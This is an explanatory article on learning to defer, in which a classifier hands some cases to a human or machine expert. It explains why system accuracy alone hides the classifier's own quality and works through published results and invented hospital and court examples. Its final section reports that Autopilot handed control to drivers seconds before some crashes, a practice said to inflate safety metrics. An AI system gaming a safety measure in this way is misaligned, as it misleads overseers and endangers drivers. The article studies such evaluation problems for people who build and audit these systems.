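# Learning to defer to an expert: scoring the classifier separately from the expert

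## What happens when a classifier can hand a case to an expert?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning in which models answer some cases themselves and hand the rest to an expert, usually a human specialist. Researchers have proposed it for reading medical images, moderating online content and predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The expert can also be a machine. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, describes language models that pass uncertain questions to larger, more accurate and more expensive ones. In all these arrangements, the accuracy of the final answers depends on the model's skill, the expert's skill and the choice of cases to hand over, and a single accuracy figure does not separate the three.

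Suppose a hospital has a model that labels chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. For each scan, the hospital either records the model's label or has a radiologist read the scan and records the radiologist's label instead. The trained model is the *classifier*, written f. The radiologist is the *expert*, which here means whoever decides the cases the classifier doesn't answer (a person, a group of people or another model), whether or not they are better than the classifier. A third component, the *rejector*, decides for each scan which of the two will answer. Its decision is R, with R = 1 if it defers the scan to the expert and R = 0 if the classifier answers. The classifier, rejector and expert together form the *system*, which gives one final answer per case.

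The rejector has to decide from the input x, here the scan, before anyone knows the true label y. It may decide at random, deferring a scan with some *deferral probability* π(x). *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), the paper that named learning to defer, uses a neural network to output π and draws R at random with that probability during training. After training, the system defers every case with π above 0.5. For a deterministic rejector like this, π is in effect always 0 or 1.

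A *score* is the quality of one answer to one case, higher being better: S for the classifier's answer and V for the expert's. With accuracy as the measure, each is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The final answer to a case then has the score

(1 − R)·S + R·V.

The *coverage*, c, is the share of cases that the classifier answers itself. Much of the literature uses losses instead of scores, and for accuracy the loss is 1 minus the score. S is also defined for a deferred scan, because the classifier would have given it some label even if nobody sees it.

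### A fixed price for not answering

The idea of letting a classifier decline a case is much older than learning to defer. C. K. Chow studied it in 1957, for machines that recognise printed characters, and again in 1970. He assigned a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and a fixed amount k to declining. If the most probable label has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should decline whenever 1 − p is at least k, or equivalently whenever p ≤ 1 − k.

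With k = 0.2, the classifier answers only when its most likely label has a probability above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability above that threshold is irrelevant, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. With two labels and a penalty above 0.5 for abstaining, the classifier never abstains, because one of the labels always has a probability of at least 0.5. The penalty can also differ from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in that form. Somebody still has to supply k from outside the framework, which doesn't describe who handles the case after the classifier abstains, or how well.

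Proposals for breast-cancer screening work in much the same way. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes a system that refers a mammogram to a radiologist when its certainty is too low. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* reports that this "decision-referral" approach had a sensitivity (the share of cancers found) of 89.8% and a specificity (the share of healthy exams cleared) of 94.4%. The software alone reached 84.6% and 91.3%, and the average unaided radiologist 87.2% and 93.4%. The combination beat both, but its radiologists also had AI assistance while reading, so the improvement cannot be attributed to referral alone.

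*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* used data from Norway's breast screening programme to calculate the effect of letting software clear every exam with a low risk score. This would have spared radiologists 55.4% of 99,489 exams, but would have labelled 15 of the 688 screen-detected cancers negative. The cut-off depends only on the software's output, so it would be the same whether the next reader were a breast specialist or a trainee.

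### Charging the expert's own mistakes

Madras and colleagues changed one term. In their pipeline the model comes first and either predicts or passes. If it passes, a decision-maker outside the designers' control gives the answer, possibly with information that the model lacks. Passing therefore costs whatever the decision-maker's answer turns out to cost on that case. Written as losses to add up over all cases, the two objectives are

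rejection: (1 − R)·(classifier's loss) + R·k

deferral: (1 − R)·(classifier's loss) + R·(expert's loss).

They then proved that the first objective is a special case of the second. Suppose the expert's loss is the same number α on every case, and the deferral objective includes a fixed penalty d for each handover. Each deferred case then has a loss of α + d. Setting d = k − α makes that loss k, so the two objectives agree for every classifier and rejector.

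A rejector acts before the expert has answered, so the condition requires only that the expert's expected loss be the same for every input. If a loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, an expert who errs equally often on every kind of case meets it, although only one who is always right or always wrong has literally constant loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, simulated radiologists reading chest X-rays. The radiologists' accuracy could depend on whether the scan showed support devices, since patients with these devices have a medical history the radiologist may know. One method deferred on the classifier's confidence alone, and another compared that confidence with an estimate of the radiologist's. The second method did better for every simulated radiologist except the one who was right 70% of the time on both kinds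 of scan, for whom the two methods performed equally well.

Real experts are rarely equally accurate on all cases. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that is very inaccurate on amelanocytic melanoma, the kind without pigment, and so learns to pass on any case that might be one. Under the reject option, that is the right thing to do. But if the doctor who receives these cases is even less accurate on them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor knows an illness well, the model should pass more often than its own uncertainty would suggest.

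They tested the point on records of criminal defendants, using a simulated decision-maker who had extra information but whose answers they flipped 30% of the time for people below the mean age. This decision-maker was less accurate overall than the model, but the best deferring systems still beat both the decision-maker and an ordinary classifier working alone, by deferring more on older defendants, where the decision-maker was reliable. Although the test was a simulation, it is fair evidence that a weaker expert can be worth consulting if the rejector picks the right cases.

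An expert's loss can also change with the time of day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a mammography workshop with 197 radiologists, whose specificity fell from 82.74% early in the morning to 71.70% by the end of the same morning. A rejector tuned to the early figure would defer too many scans to the radiologists by noon.

### The system loss and its ideal rule

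Mozannar and Sontag put the objective into the form that most later work uses. Write m for the expert's answer, and let 1{…} be 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. With right and wrong answers as the only thing that matters, the *system loss* is

L(f, R) = E[ (1 − R(x))·1{f(x) ≠ y} + R(x)·1{m ≠ y} ],

where E is the average over cases and over the expert's answers. This is 1 minus the mean score of the final answers.

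Which classifier and rejector make it smallest? It is enough to look at one input at a time. If the classifier keeps the case, it can do no better than name the most probable label. Call that label's probability p(x). If the expert takes the case, the answer is right with some probability q(x). Keeping costs 1 − p(x) on average and deferring costs 1 − q(x), so the ideal system works like this:

- the classifier predicts the most probable label given x;
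- the rejector defers when q(x) ≥ p(x), that is, when the expert is at least as likely to be right as that label.

Ties go to the expert. This rule differs from Chow's only in replacing 1 − k with q(x), so the penalty for abstaining is now the expert's chance of being wrong on this particular input. If the expert's time also costs something, say d per case, the threshold drops to q(x) − d and the classifier keeps more cases.

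Three invented scans show how the rules come apart.

| Scan | Most probable label | p(x) | q(x) | Ideal rule | Chow's rule, k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no pneumonia | 0.90 | 0.97 | defer | answer |
| B | pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.85 | defer | abstain |
| C | pneumonia | 0.60 | 0.55 | answer | abstain |

The classifier is equally confident on scans B and C, so Chow's rule has to treat them alike. The ideal rule defers on B but leaves C to the classifier, because the radiologist is close to guessing on scans like C. It also defers on A, where the classifier is fairly likely to be right but the radiologist is even more likely to be. The ideal rule's expected score over the three scans is (0.97 + 0.85 + 0.60)/3, or about 0.81. Sending Chow's abstentions to the same radiologist gives (0.90 + 0.85 + 0.55)/3, or about 0.77, which is worse than the 0.79 the radiologist would have scored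 by reading all three scans alone.

Even if the classifier is ideal, q(x) can exceed p(x). By definition, nobody who sees only the scan can be right more often than p(x), but the radiologist may also have examined the patient or read the notes, and q(x) averages over all of that. Mou and colleagues also observe that an expert with knowledge the classifier lacks can outperform the best possible classifier. Actual classifiers fall short of the ideal, so an expert without any private information can still be worth consulting if they are better at reading scans.

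### Training in stages or together

The designer has to estimate p(x) and q(x) from data, normally a set of past cases with both the true label and the expert's answer. There are two ways to do this.

In *staged* training (called "two-stage" in many papers), designers first train the classifier on the labels as usual, then freeze it and add a rejector. The simplest rejector uses two cut-offs on the classifier's output. The system answers "no" below the lower cut-off, answers "yes" above the upper one, and defers in between. Madras and colleagues also tried this, and noted that it fails with an expert whose reliability varies across cases, because the cut-offs depend only on the classifier's output. A better staged rejector uses a second model, trained to predict whether the expert will be right, and compares its confidence with the classifier's.

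Staging is also the natural choice when the classifier is a commercial product that the hospital cannot retrain. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) made that assumption in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, which they describe as the first test of learning to defer on medical images with real radiologists' readings. They used 324 chest X-rays and pooled the readings of up to ten radiologists into one expert. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of labels and the radiologists on 91.9%. The ordinary staged system was right on 92.0%, no better than the AI alone, and the researchers suspect overfitting on a small dataset. Adding a third option, a radiologist who sees the AI's suggestion, raised accuracy to 97.5%.

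In *joint* training, the classifier and the rejector learn together from one objective. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces this approach to Corinna Cortes, Giulia DeSalvo and Mehryar Mohri, and credits Madras and colleagues with bringing the human's decisions into the objective. The system loss is too hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smoother one that treats "defer" as one more label. For example, a network that sorts images into ten classes gets an eleventh output. Training pushes up the output for the true label, and also pushes up the "defer" output on cases where the expert was right. The trained system defers when that output is at least as high as every other. Mozannar and Sontag proved that minimising this substitute loss leads to the ideal rule, provided the network can represent any function.

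Under the same generous assumption, a staged system with two well-estimated confidences reaches the same result. When the classifier is too simple, or the data too few, to get everything right, a joint objective can do better by letting the classifier concentrate on the cases it will keep. In an artificial test with linear models, Mozannar and Sontag found that their joint method beat the staged comparison of confidences by 6.39 percentage points of system accuracy on average. This gain has a drawback. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) explain that joint training does not penalize the classifier's mistakes on deferred cases, whereas separate training pushes it to be right on those cases too.

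The usual objective scores only the final answer, so the label the classifier would have put on a deferred scan has no effect. A team can therefore train a system and report its accuracy in good faith without ever measuring how good the classifier is. In a test on small photographs with human annotations, Mozannar and Sontag report a system accuracy of 96.29%. The classifier kept 51.67% of the images (its coverage) and was 99.2% accurate on them. Its accuracy on the other 48% is not reported, so we can't calculate its *counterfactual score*, the score it would have had if it had answered everything.

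*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports the classifier's standalone accuracy alongside the system's for images of clothing. One staged system with eight experts averaged 90.36%, while its classifier alone averaged 91.34%. The gap is smaller than the spread between training runs, so it does not establish that deferring reduced accuracy, but a reader who saw only the system's accuracy would have had no reason to check.

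## What does each score measure, and how do they add up?

An evaluator of the hospital's pneumonia system could in principle give every scan two marks, one for the classifier's label and one for the radiologist's. The rejector leaves some scans to the classifier and defers the rest to the radiologist, so the marks fall into four cells.

| | Answered scans (R = 0) | Deferred scans (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
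| Classifier's score, S | on record | usually hidden |
| Expert's score, V | usually hidden | on record |

In ordinary use, only two of these cells have data, because the radiologist never reads the scans the classifier kept, and nobody records the label the classifier would have given the scans it passed to the radiologist. Scoring any answer also requires the true label, so we assume from here on that the evaluator has it.

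Whether the classifier can be scored on deferred scans depends on who is evaluating it. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) distinguish two scenarios in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*. A development team running an internal test can usually call the model on every case, including the deferred ones. An outside evaluator may see the model's answers only where the system used them, because calling the model is expensive, has side effects or discloses sensitive data, or because the owner doesn't want to release unused predictions to an auditor. This restricted form is called *black-box evaluation*. In both scenarios, the human's answers exist only for the deferred cases.

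Research datasets often include more human labels. Each of the small photographs Mozannar and Sontag used had about fifty, so they could fill in all four cells.

### Six numbers

Six quantities summarise the cells. As before, E is the average over cases, and a vertical bar restricts the average to the cases described to its right.

- *Coverage*, c: the share of cases with R = 0.
- *Selective score*, a = E[S | R = 0]: the classifier's mean score on the cases it answers.
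- *Hidden score*, b = E[S | R = 1]: the mean score its unused predictions would have had on the cases it deferred.
- *Expert's deferred-case score*, e = E[V | R = 1]: the expert's mean score on the cases it receives.
- *Counterfactual score*, ψ = E[S] = c·a + (1 − c)·b: the mean score of the same trained classifier if it had answered every case.
- *System score*, σ = c·a + (1 − c)·e: the mean score of the final answers, whoever gave them.

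*Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) proposes the counterfactual score for classifiers that can decline a case with no expert to take it, then extends it to learning to defer. The score does not include the expert's answers, even if the classifier learned from the expert.

One experiment is small enough to work out the classifier's four numbers by hand. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that watches microscope footage of two membrane sacs and either decides whether a thin neck still joins them or abstains. On 11 real pairs, it answered eight and got them all right, so c = 8/11 and a = 1. When forced to answer all 11, it got ten right, so ψ = 10/11. Two of the three answers it had withheld were therefore right, so b = 2/3. The experiment has no expert, so there is no e or σ.

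Ten of the 11 pairs really were joined, so a rule that always answered "joined" would also have scored 10/11. The forced score is therefore no evidence that the classifier can tell the two conditions apart, as Jhawar and colleagues acknowledge. Like any accuracy, a counterfactual accuracy can be misleadingly high when most cases belong to one class.

On their much larger simulated datasets, the classifier was right on 91.01% of cases when it had to answer everything. At a target coverage of 80%, its error rate on the cases it accepted was 4.25%, which makes the selective score 95.75%. Solving 0.9101 = 0.8 × 0.9575 + 0.2·b gives a hidden score of about 72%. The gap between the selective and counterfactual scores is always

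a − ψ = (1 − c)(a − b),

so the two agree only if the classifier defers nothing or would have done equally well on the cases it deferred. Deferring at random has that result on average, but a rejector that deferred at random would be of little use.

### What the system gains by deferring

The system score and the counterfactual score have a term in common. Using R to pick out the deferred cases, they are

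ψ = E[(1 − R)·S] + E[R·S]

σ = E[(1 − R)·S] + E[R·V].

On the answered cases, the classifier's answer is the final answer either way, so those terms cancel when one score is subtracted from the other:

σ − ψ = E[R·(V − S)] = (1 − c)(e − b).

The difference e − b is the *effect of deferring*, the mean gain on a deferred case from using the expert's answer instead of the classifier's. Palomba and colleagues prove the same identity for accuracy on a test set. A two-point gain for the whole system could come from deferring 4% of cases with a mean gain of 50 points, or from deferring 40% with a mean gain of five. The system score doesn't distinguish between these, although the second sends a radiologist ten times as many cases.

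The selective score a, the classifier's accuracy on the cases it answered, has dropped out. The expert's accuracy on the cases it received should be compared with b, the classifier's accuracy on those same cases. Comparing it with a is natural because those are the two figures on record, but a covers different cases.

### Two classifiers and two experts

Choe and colleagues give an example with 100 cases scattered over a square, 50 in the left half and 50 in the right. Classifier A is correct on every case on the left and on 80% of those on the right. It answers every case on the left but defers four out of five on the right. (The paper's formula for the abstention rule swaps the two halves, but its arithmetic matches the description here.) On the right, A answers ten cases, eight of them correctly, and defers 40, of which it would have classified 32 correctly. Classifier B defers in the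 same way but is correct on only 60% of the cases on the right, so it answers six of the ten correctly and would have classified 24 of the 40 deferred cases correctly.

Their example has no expert, so suppose we add one who gets 36 of the 40 deferred cases right, or 90%. A weaker replacement gets 28 of the 40 right, or 70%.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, c | 0.60 | 0.60 |
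| Selective score, a | 58/60 ≈ 0.97 | 56/60 ≈ 0.93 |
| Hidden score, b | 32/40 = 0.80 | 24/40 = 0.60 |
| Counterfactual score, ψ | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| System score, σ, with the 90% expert | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| System score, σ, with the 70% expert | 0.86 | 0.84 |

With the better expert, deferring adds 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.80) = 0.04 to A's score and 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.60) = 0.12 to B's. With the weaker expert, deferring lowers A's score by 0.04 and raises B's by 0.04. The expert and the 40 cases are the same for both classifiers, so the effects differ only because the expert replaces more correct answers from A than from B.

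As classifiers, A and B are ten points apart. As systems they are two points apart with either expert, because eight of the ten extra cases that A gets right are among those it defers, where the expert's answer replaces its own. Somebody choosing between the two on system scores alone would think them nearly equivalent. And a hospital that had only the weaker expert would do best to buy A and switch deferring off, since A alone scores 0.90 and the best system with that expert scores 0.86. No system score reveals that option. (Choe and colleagues wrote the example to contrast their score with an older one that prefers B, because B's hidden predictions are worse.)

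The better expert is right on 90% of the deferred cases, while A would have been right on only 80% of them. The recorded figures are also misleading here, because they compare the expert's 90% with A's 97% on the cases A answers, which makes the expert look less accurate.

Since e − b is an average, it offsets gains against losses. When the better expert works with A, the expert is right on 36 deferred cases and A would have been right on 32. The expert may have corrected four of A's mistakes and introduced none, or could equally have corrected all eight of A's mistakes and got four other cases wrong that A would have got right. To tell which happened, the evaluator needs both the expert's and A's answers to each case.

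### Changing only the rejector

The system score combines the classifier's overall quality, the expert's overall quality, and the choice of which cases go to the expert. The effect of that choice is visible when A stays the same and only the rejector changes. Suppose the expert is right on 90% of cases, whichever ones are deferred.

| What A defers | c | a | b | ψ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 cases on the right | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
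| 40 cases on the right | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 20 cases from each half | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40 cases on the left | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

The selective score ranges from 0.83 to 1.00 and the system score from 0.86 to 0.95, even though the classifier and the expert don't change. The counterfactual score stays at 0.90 because the rejector only moves cases between the answered and deferred columns, and ψ scores the classifier on both. In the bottom row, the rejector defers exactly the cases that A never gets wrong, and the expert's occasional errors on them lower the system score by four points.

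This holds for a classifier that is already trained. If the designers change the rejector and retrain it together with the classifier, they get a different classifier with its own counterfactual score.

### Reading a published table

With these identities, we can calculate figures that the papers don't report from the ones they do. Mozannar and Sontag tested their method on CIFAR10H, the set of photographs with human labels, in which the task is to sort images into ten classes. They simulated an average annotator by drawing an answer at random from the labels people had given each image. They had only a few thousand images with human labels and 50,000 without, so their main method first predicted where the annotator would err on those 50,000 and then trained on all the images. A "2-step" version trained on the large set and learned to defer on the small one. The baseline was the staged comparison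 of two confidences from the previous section.

Their table gives the system's accuracy, the coverage, and a column headed "classifier", which is the accuracy on non-deferred images, or a. The right-hand column below is not in the paper. It comes from rearranging the formula for the system score:

e = (σ − c·a)/(1 − c).

| Method | σ | c | a | Implied e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 96.29% | 51.67% | 99.2% | 93.2% |
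| 2-step version | 96.03% | 60.81% | 98.11% | 92.8% |
| Confidence baseline | 95.09% | 79.48% | 96.09% | 91.2% |

In the main method, the classifier labeled 51.67% of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right, which is 51.3% of all images. The whole system got 96.29% right, so the annotator must have correctly labeled the other 45.0%. The classifier deferred 48.33% of the images to the annotator, whose accuracy on them was therefore 93.2%.

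These figures are approximate because the published ones are averages over ten random splits of the data. The baseline's figure, 91.2%, is the least certain. The baseline defers only a fifth of the images, so a change of 0.4 points in its system accuracy, the spread the paper reports, would move the implied figure by about two points. The order of the three implied figures is therefore not very reliable.

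It is safer to compare the annotator's scores on the deferred images with the annotator's accuracy over all images, which Mozannar and Sontag put at 95.22%. The annotator was less accurate than that on the deferred images under every method, most likely because the images the rejectors defer are also hard for people. Difficulty varies by class, for example, with the annotator right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses.

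We can also use the overall figure to calculate the fourth cell, the annotator's accuracy on the images the classifier kept. For the main method, this is about 97.1%, compared with the classifier's 99.2% on the same images, so keeping them was better than deferring them. For the baseline, it is about 96.3%, compared with the classifier's 96.1%, so keeping the images gained nothing. The baseline's system accuracy of 95.09% is about what the annotator would have scored by labelling everything.

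So the published table and one number from the text give both of the expert's cells and one of the classifier's, leaving only b unknown. Mozannar and Sontag describe their method as an impressive 3.1 points better than the baseline on the images where the classifier has to predict. But their classifier answered 52% of the images, while the baseline's answered 79%. A classifier usually scores higher when it answers only the images that are easiest for it, so the 3.1 points may reflect stricter selection as much as a better classifier.

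### How far the missing cell can move the score

Accuracy on any set of cases lies between 0 and 1. Putting the two extremes in place of b gives the worst-case bounds

c·a ≤ ψ ≤ c·a + (1 − c).

At the lower end the classifier would have been wrong on every deferred case, and at the upper end right on every one.

| Method | Lowest possible ψ | Highest possible ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 51.3% | 99.6% |
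| 2-step version | 59.7% | 98.9% |
| Confidence baseline | 76.4% | 96.9% |

The baseline's interval lies entirely inside the main method's, so the published figures cannot be used to tell which of the two has the better classifier. The same problem arises with classifiers A and B. Someone who saw only the cases they answered could place A between 0.58 and 0.98 and B between 0.56 and 0.96, but could not tell that they are actually ten points apart.

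The width of the interval is 1 − c, the share of cases deferred. Unlike a margin of error, it wouldn't shrink with a larger test set. Choe and colleagues explain that if a rejector always defers certain inputs, the classifier can be arbitrarily bad on them without any effect on the data. The interval is wider for scores with a greater range. The Brier score, in the form they use, is 1 minus the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. It runs from −1 to 1, which doubles the width. A score with no lower limit, such as the logarithm of the probability given to the true label, has no worst case.

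The gain from deferring, σ − ψ, is just as uncertain. For the main method, it could be anything from −3.3 to +45.0 points. Unless the expert was right on every deferred case, the classifier might have done better on those cases, so system accuracy, coverage and selective accuracy alone can never prove that deferring helped.

The classifier was almost certainly wrong on some of the images it deferred. Elsewhere in the paper, an ordinary classifier trained on the same 50,000 images reached 90.47% accuracy. If the baseline's classifier was about that good, its hidden score on the deferred images was roughly 69%, and the annotator's 91% on the same images was a large improvement. This assumption is reasonable for the baseline, which trains its classifier without regard to the annotator. It is less safe for the main method, where predicting the right label competes with deferring during training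 on every image the annotator gets right.

The accuracy of guessing, which is 10% for ten classes, can't replace the lower bound because a classifier can score below it. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* includes a jointly trained system on the same human-labelled photographs whose classifier averaged 6.0% accuracy over three training runs, while the system as a whole was right on 94.8%.

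### The same sums with the missing number supplied

That paper can show this because it reports the classifier's accuracy without deferral next to the system's accuracy. Its "classifier accuracy" column contains ψ, while Mozannar and Sontag's similarly named column contains a, so the two columns measure different quantities.

The paper reports c, ψ and σ, so the effect of deferring can be calculated as (σ − ψ)/(1 − c). The rows below come from two of the paper's experiments on images in ten classes. One used eight simulated experts, each right about 70% of the time or a little less, and the other used five human labels per image. The paper's own method, "decoupled", trains the classifier's outputs separately from the estimates of the experts. The "extra label" method is Mozannar and Sontag's loss, extended to several experts.

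| Experts and method | c | ψ | σ | σ − ψ | e − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, decoupled | 0.961 | 0.909 | 0.918 | +0.009 | +0.23 |
| Simulated, extra label | 0.529 | 0.902 | 0.815 | −0.087 | −0.18 |
| Human, decoupled | 0.517 | 0.892 | 0.960 | +0.068 | +0.14 |
| Human, extra label | 0.248 | 0.889 | 0.953 | +0.064 | +0.09 |

With the simulated experts, the two classifiers are within a point of each other in accuracy, but the two systems are ten points apart. The decoupled system defers only 4% of images. On those images the experts are about 23 points more accurate than the classifier, although rounding in the published figures means the true difference could be anywhere from 20 to 26. The extra-label system defers almost half of the images. Deferring makes it nearly nine points less accurate than its own classifier, because the experts are right on about 70% of the deferred images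 and the classifier would have been right on about 88%.

With human labels, the two methods differ by less than a point in both system accuracy and classifier accuracy. But the extra-label system defers 75% of the images to people, compared with 48% for the decoupled system. The additional images give the extra-label system no advantage, so its gain per deferred image is smaller.

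## Why score the classifier as if it had never deferred?

For learning to defer, Choe and colleagues describe the counterfactual score ψ as the whole system's expected score if the classifier had never deferred. Every final answer would then be the classifier's own, so they treat ψ as a measure of the classifier and suggest a different score for judging the classifier and the expert together.

### The same classifier with deferral switched off

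The hypothetical changes only R, which is set to 0 for every case. The cases stay the same, and the classifier keeps the weights it had at the end of training.

It is easy to confuse this with asking how accurate the classifier would have been if its designers had trained it without the option to defer. The two numbers can be very far apart. The jointly trained classifier that got 6.0% of photographs right has a counterfactual score of 0.06, although an ordinary classifier gets about 90% of such photographs right. A team that wants to know what this model will do when nobody is there to take its deferrals needs the 6%, while the 90% is relevant to a team deciding whether to train a new one. (Whether a classifier trained around its expert has a meaningful score of its own is a separate problem.)

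An evaluator can get a label from the classifier even for cases it would defer. In a staged system this is simple, because the designers trained the classifier to label every case and the rejector only decides whether anyone uses the label. In a network with "defer" as an extra output, the evaluator ignores that output and takes the ordinary label with the highest score.

For scan B from the first section, the probability of pneumonia is 0.60 and the probability that the radiologist is right is 0.85. A network that perfectly minimised Mozannar and Sontag's loss would produce the following outputs for this scan.

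| Output | Value | Rescaled without "defer" |
|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | 0.60/1.85 ≈ 0.32 | 0.60 |
| no pneumonia | 0.40/1.85 ≈ 0.22 | 0.40 |
| defer | 0.85/1.85 ≈ 0.46 | |

"Defer" is the highest output, so the radiologist reads the scan. The forced answer is "pneumonia", which is all an evaluator needs to calculate accuracy. The Brier score requires probabilities, so the evaluator would rescale the two remaining outputs to add up to 1. For this ideal network, rescaling recovers the original 0.60 and 0.40, but a real network's rescaled outputs would only approximate them.

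Systems that defer between two cut-offs are harder to score this way, because forcing an answer requires a single cut-off, which they don't have. Madras and colleagues remark that in their version of this design, the value of the model's prediction becomes irrelevant once it falls between the cut-offs. Suppose a system defers between 0.3 and 0.8, and its output for a scan is 0.55. The forced answer is "pneumonia" with a cut-off of 0.5 and "no pneumonia" with a cut-off of 0.6. The obvious choice is 0.5 if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but a hospital that has already decided what to do when no radiologist is available should use its own rule. Until somebody states the rule, ψ isn't fully defined for such a system.

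### If the expert doesn't answer

The counterfactual score is easiest to justify when the classifier will have to answer everything. Choe and colleagues imagine two online services that classify images. Each has a free version that abstains on some images and a paid version that never does. A customer can test only the free versions but wants to know which paid version is better. The counterfactual score, ψ, is clearly the right one here because it measures how well the paid version performs.

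The hospital example is less clear-cut. A radiologist reads the scans the software abstains on, but the hospital worries that the radiologist may also be unable to decide on some of them, or may be biased. The hospital would then sometimes have to rely on predictions the software had withheld.

How much would those predictions matter if the radiologist were only sometimes unavailable? Suppose the expert fails to answer a share u of the deferred cases, at random, and the system falls back on the classifier's label. The mean score of the final answers is then

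c·a + (1 − c)·[(1 − u)·e + u·b] = (1 − u)·σ + u·ψ.

So the result is a weighted average of the system score and the counterfactual score. With the 90% expert, classifiers A and B from the previous section had system scores of 0.94 and 0.92. If that expert doesn't answer a quarter of the deferred cases, the scores fall to 0.93 and 0.89. The gap doubles because B's predictions on the deferred cases are worse than A's.

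This calculation depends on the expert missing cases at random. If a radiologist skips only the hardest scans, the classifier will probably do worse than b on them. The hidden score b also describes the quality of the fallback better than ψ does. If a classifier answers 95% of cases itself, its hidden score could drop from 0.80 to 0.40 and ψ would fall by only 0.02. Choe and colleagues consider it just as important to know how the classifier performs on the cases it declines.

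Their other fallback example is a partly self-driving car. A classifier that recognises conditions such as the weather can alert the driver to take over when it is uncertain, but the driver may not be paying attention. There is good evidence of this from the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which examined crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering, accelerating and braking under the driver's supervision. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could identify the driver's response, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. The hazard had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes where investigators could measure this.

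These incidents were all crashes, so they leave out drivers who reacted in time, and the 82% does not measure how often drivers are inattentive. The crashes do show that a human backup can fail when it is needed. When that happens, the car's design determines whether the classifier's withheld prediction matters. A car that slows to a stop when the driver doesn't respond may never use that prediction.

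### Different experts and different deferral rates

Suppose one hospital uses classifier A with the weaker of the two experts from the previous section, and another uses classifier B with the better one. Their system scores are 0.86 and 0.92. Someone choosing a classifier by these scores would pick B, although A is ten points more accurate when both answer every case, and makes the better system with either expert. The second hospital scores higher because of its radiologist. If the first hospital replaced A with B and kept its weaker expert, its score would fall by two points. Replacing that expert with the better one would then raise it by eight.

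Selective scores have a similar problem when classifiers defer at different rates. Choe and colleagues demonstrated this by comparing two versions of the same classifier on photographs in 100 classes. One version abstained whenever the probability of its top label was below 0.8, and the other only when it was below 0.5. The more cautious version answered fewer of the images, by 20 percentage points, and its selective Brier score was 0.06 higher, so a buyer comparing selective scores would have thought it the more accurate classifier.

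In one of their simulations, the selective score hid much of the difference between two classifiers. Their selective accuracies were 0.86 and 0.81, but their counterfactual accuracies were 0.86 and 0.74. Both classifiers abstained near the boundary where they switched from one label to the other, and the weaker one benefited more from abstaining there.

The counterfactual score doesn't depend on the expert or the rejector, but it still depends on the cases. If pneumonia is easier to see in the second hospital's patients, B could have a higher ψ there than A has at the first hospital, even though A is better on any given set of scans. For a fair comparison, both classifiers have to label the same scans, or at least scans from the same patient population.

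### Auditing one group at a time

Choe and colleagues also imagine an agency auditing a classifier that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The classifier abstains on some defendants, and human judges assess them instead. The agency wants to know whether the classifier is biased against some demographic groups, so it tries to estimate how accurate the classifier would have been in each group if it had never abstained.

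An invented example shows what the other scores could miss. Two groups have 100 defendants each, and the judges are right on 80% of the deferred cases in both groups.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered by the classifier | 90 | 50 |
| Correct answers among these | 81 | 45 |
| Deferred to judges | 10 | 50 |
| Classifier would have been right | 7 | 25 |
| Selective score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
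| System score | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Counterfactual score | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The classifier seems equally accurate for both groups on the cases it answered. Accuracy differs between the groups by four points for the final decisions, and by 18 for the classifier's own predictions on all cases. The coverage figures are a warning sign, since the classifier defers half of Group 2 and only a tenth of Group 1, but they don't show how inaccurate the withheld predictions are. An agency that expects a court to reduce deferrals, perhaps because the court is short of judges, has good reason to want the last row.

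But defendants are currently affected by the final decisions, not the withheld predictions, and a fair classifier can be part of an unfair system if the judges are biased. Madras and colleagues tested such a case by training a simulated decision-maker to have unequal error rates for Black and other defendants. Their deferring model partly counteracted the bias by deferring at different rates for the two groups and adjusting how much it deferred overall. An audit of the classifier's predictions alone would have missed both the decision-maker's bias and the rejector's correction for it. An agency interested in how the courts treat defendants therefore needs the system's error rates by group, and should use the counterfactual score to find out how much of any disparity comes from the classifier.

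In practice, some predictions in this example also can't be scored, because nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in custody would have reoffended.

### Handing over just before a crash

Choe and colleagues argue that a vendor could also use deferral to artificially limit its liability. They report that NHTSA found 16 incidents in which Autopilot handed control to the driver in the last seconds before a crash, thereby "artificially inflating the safety metrics".

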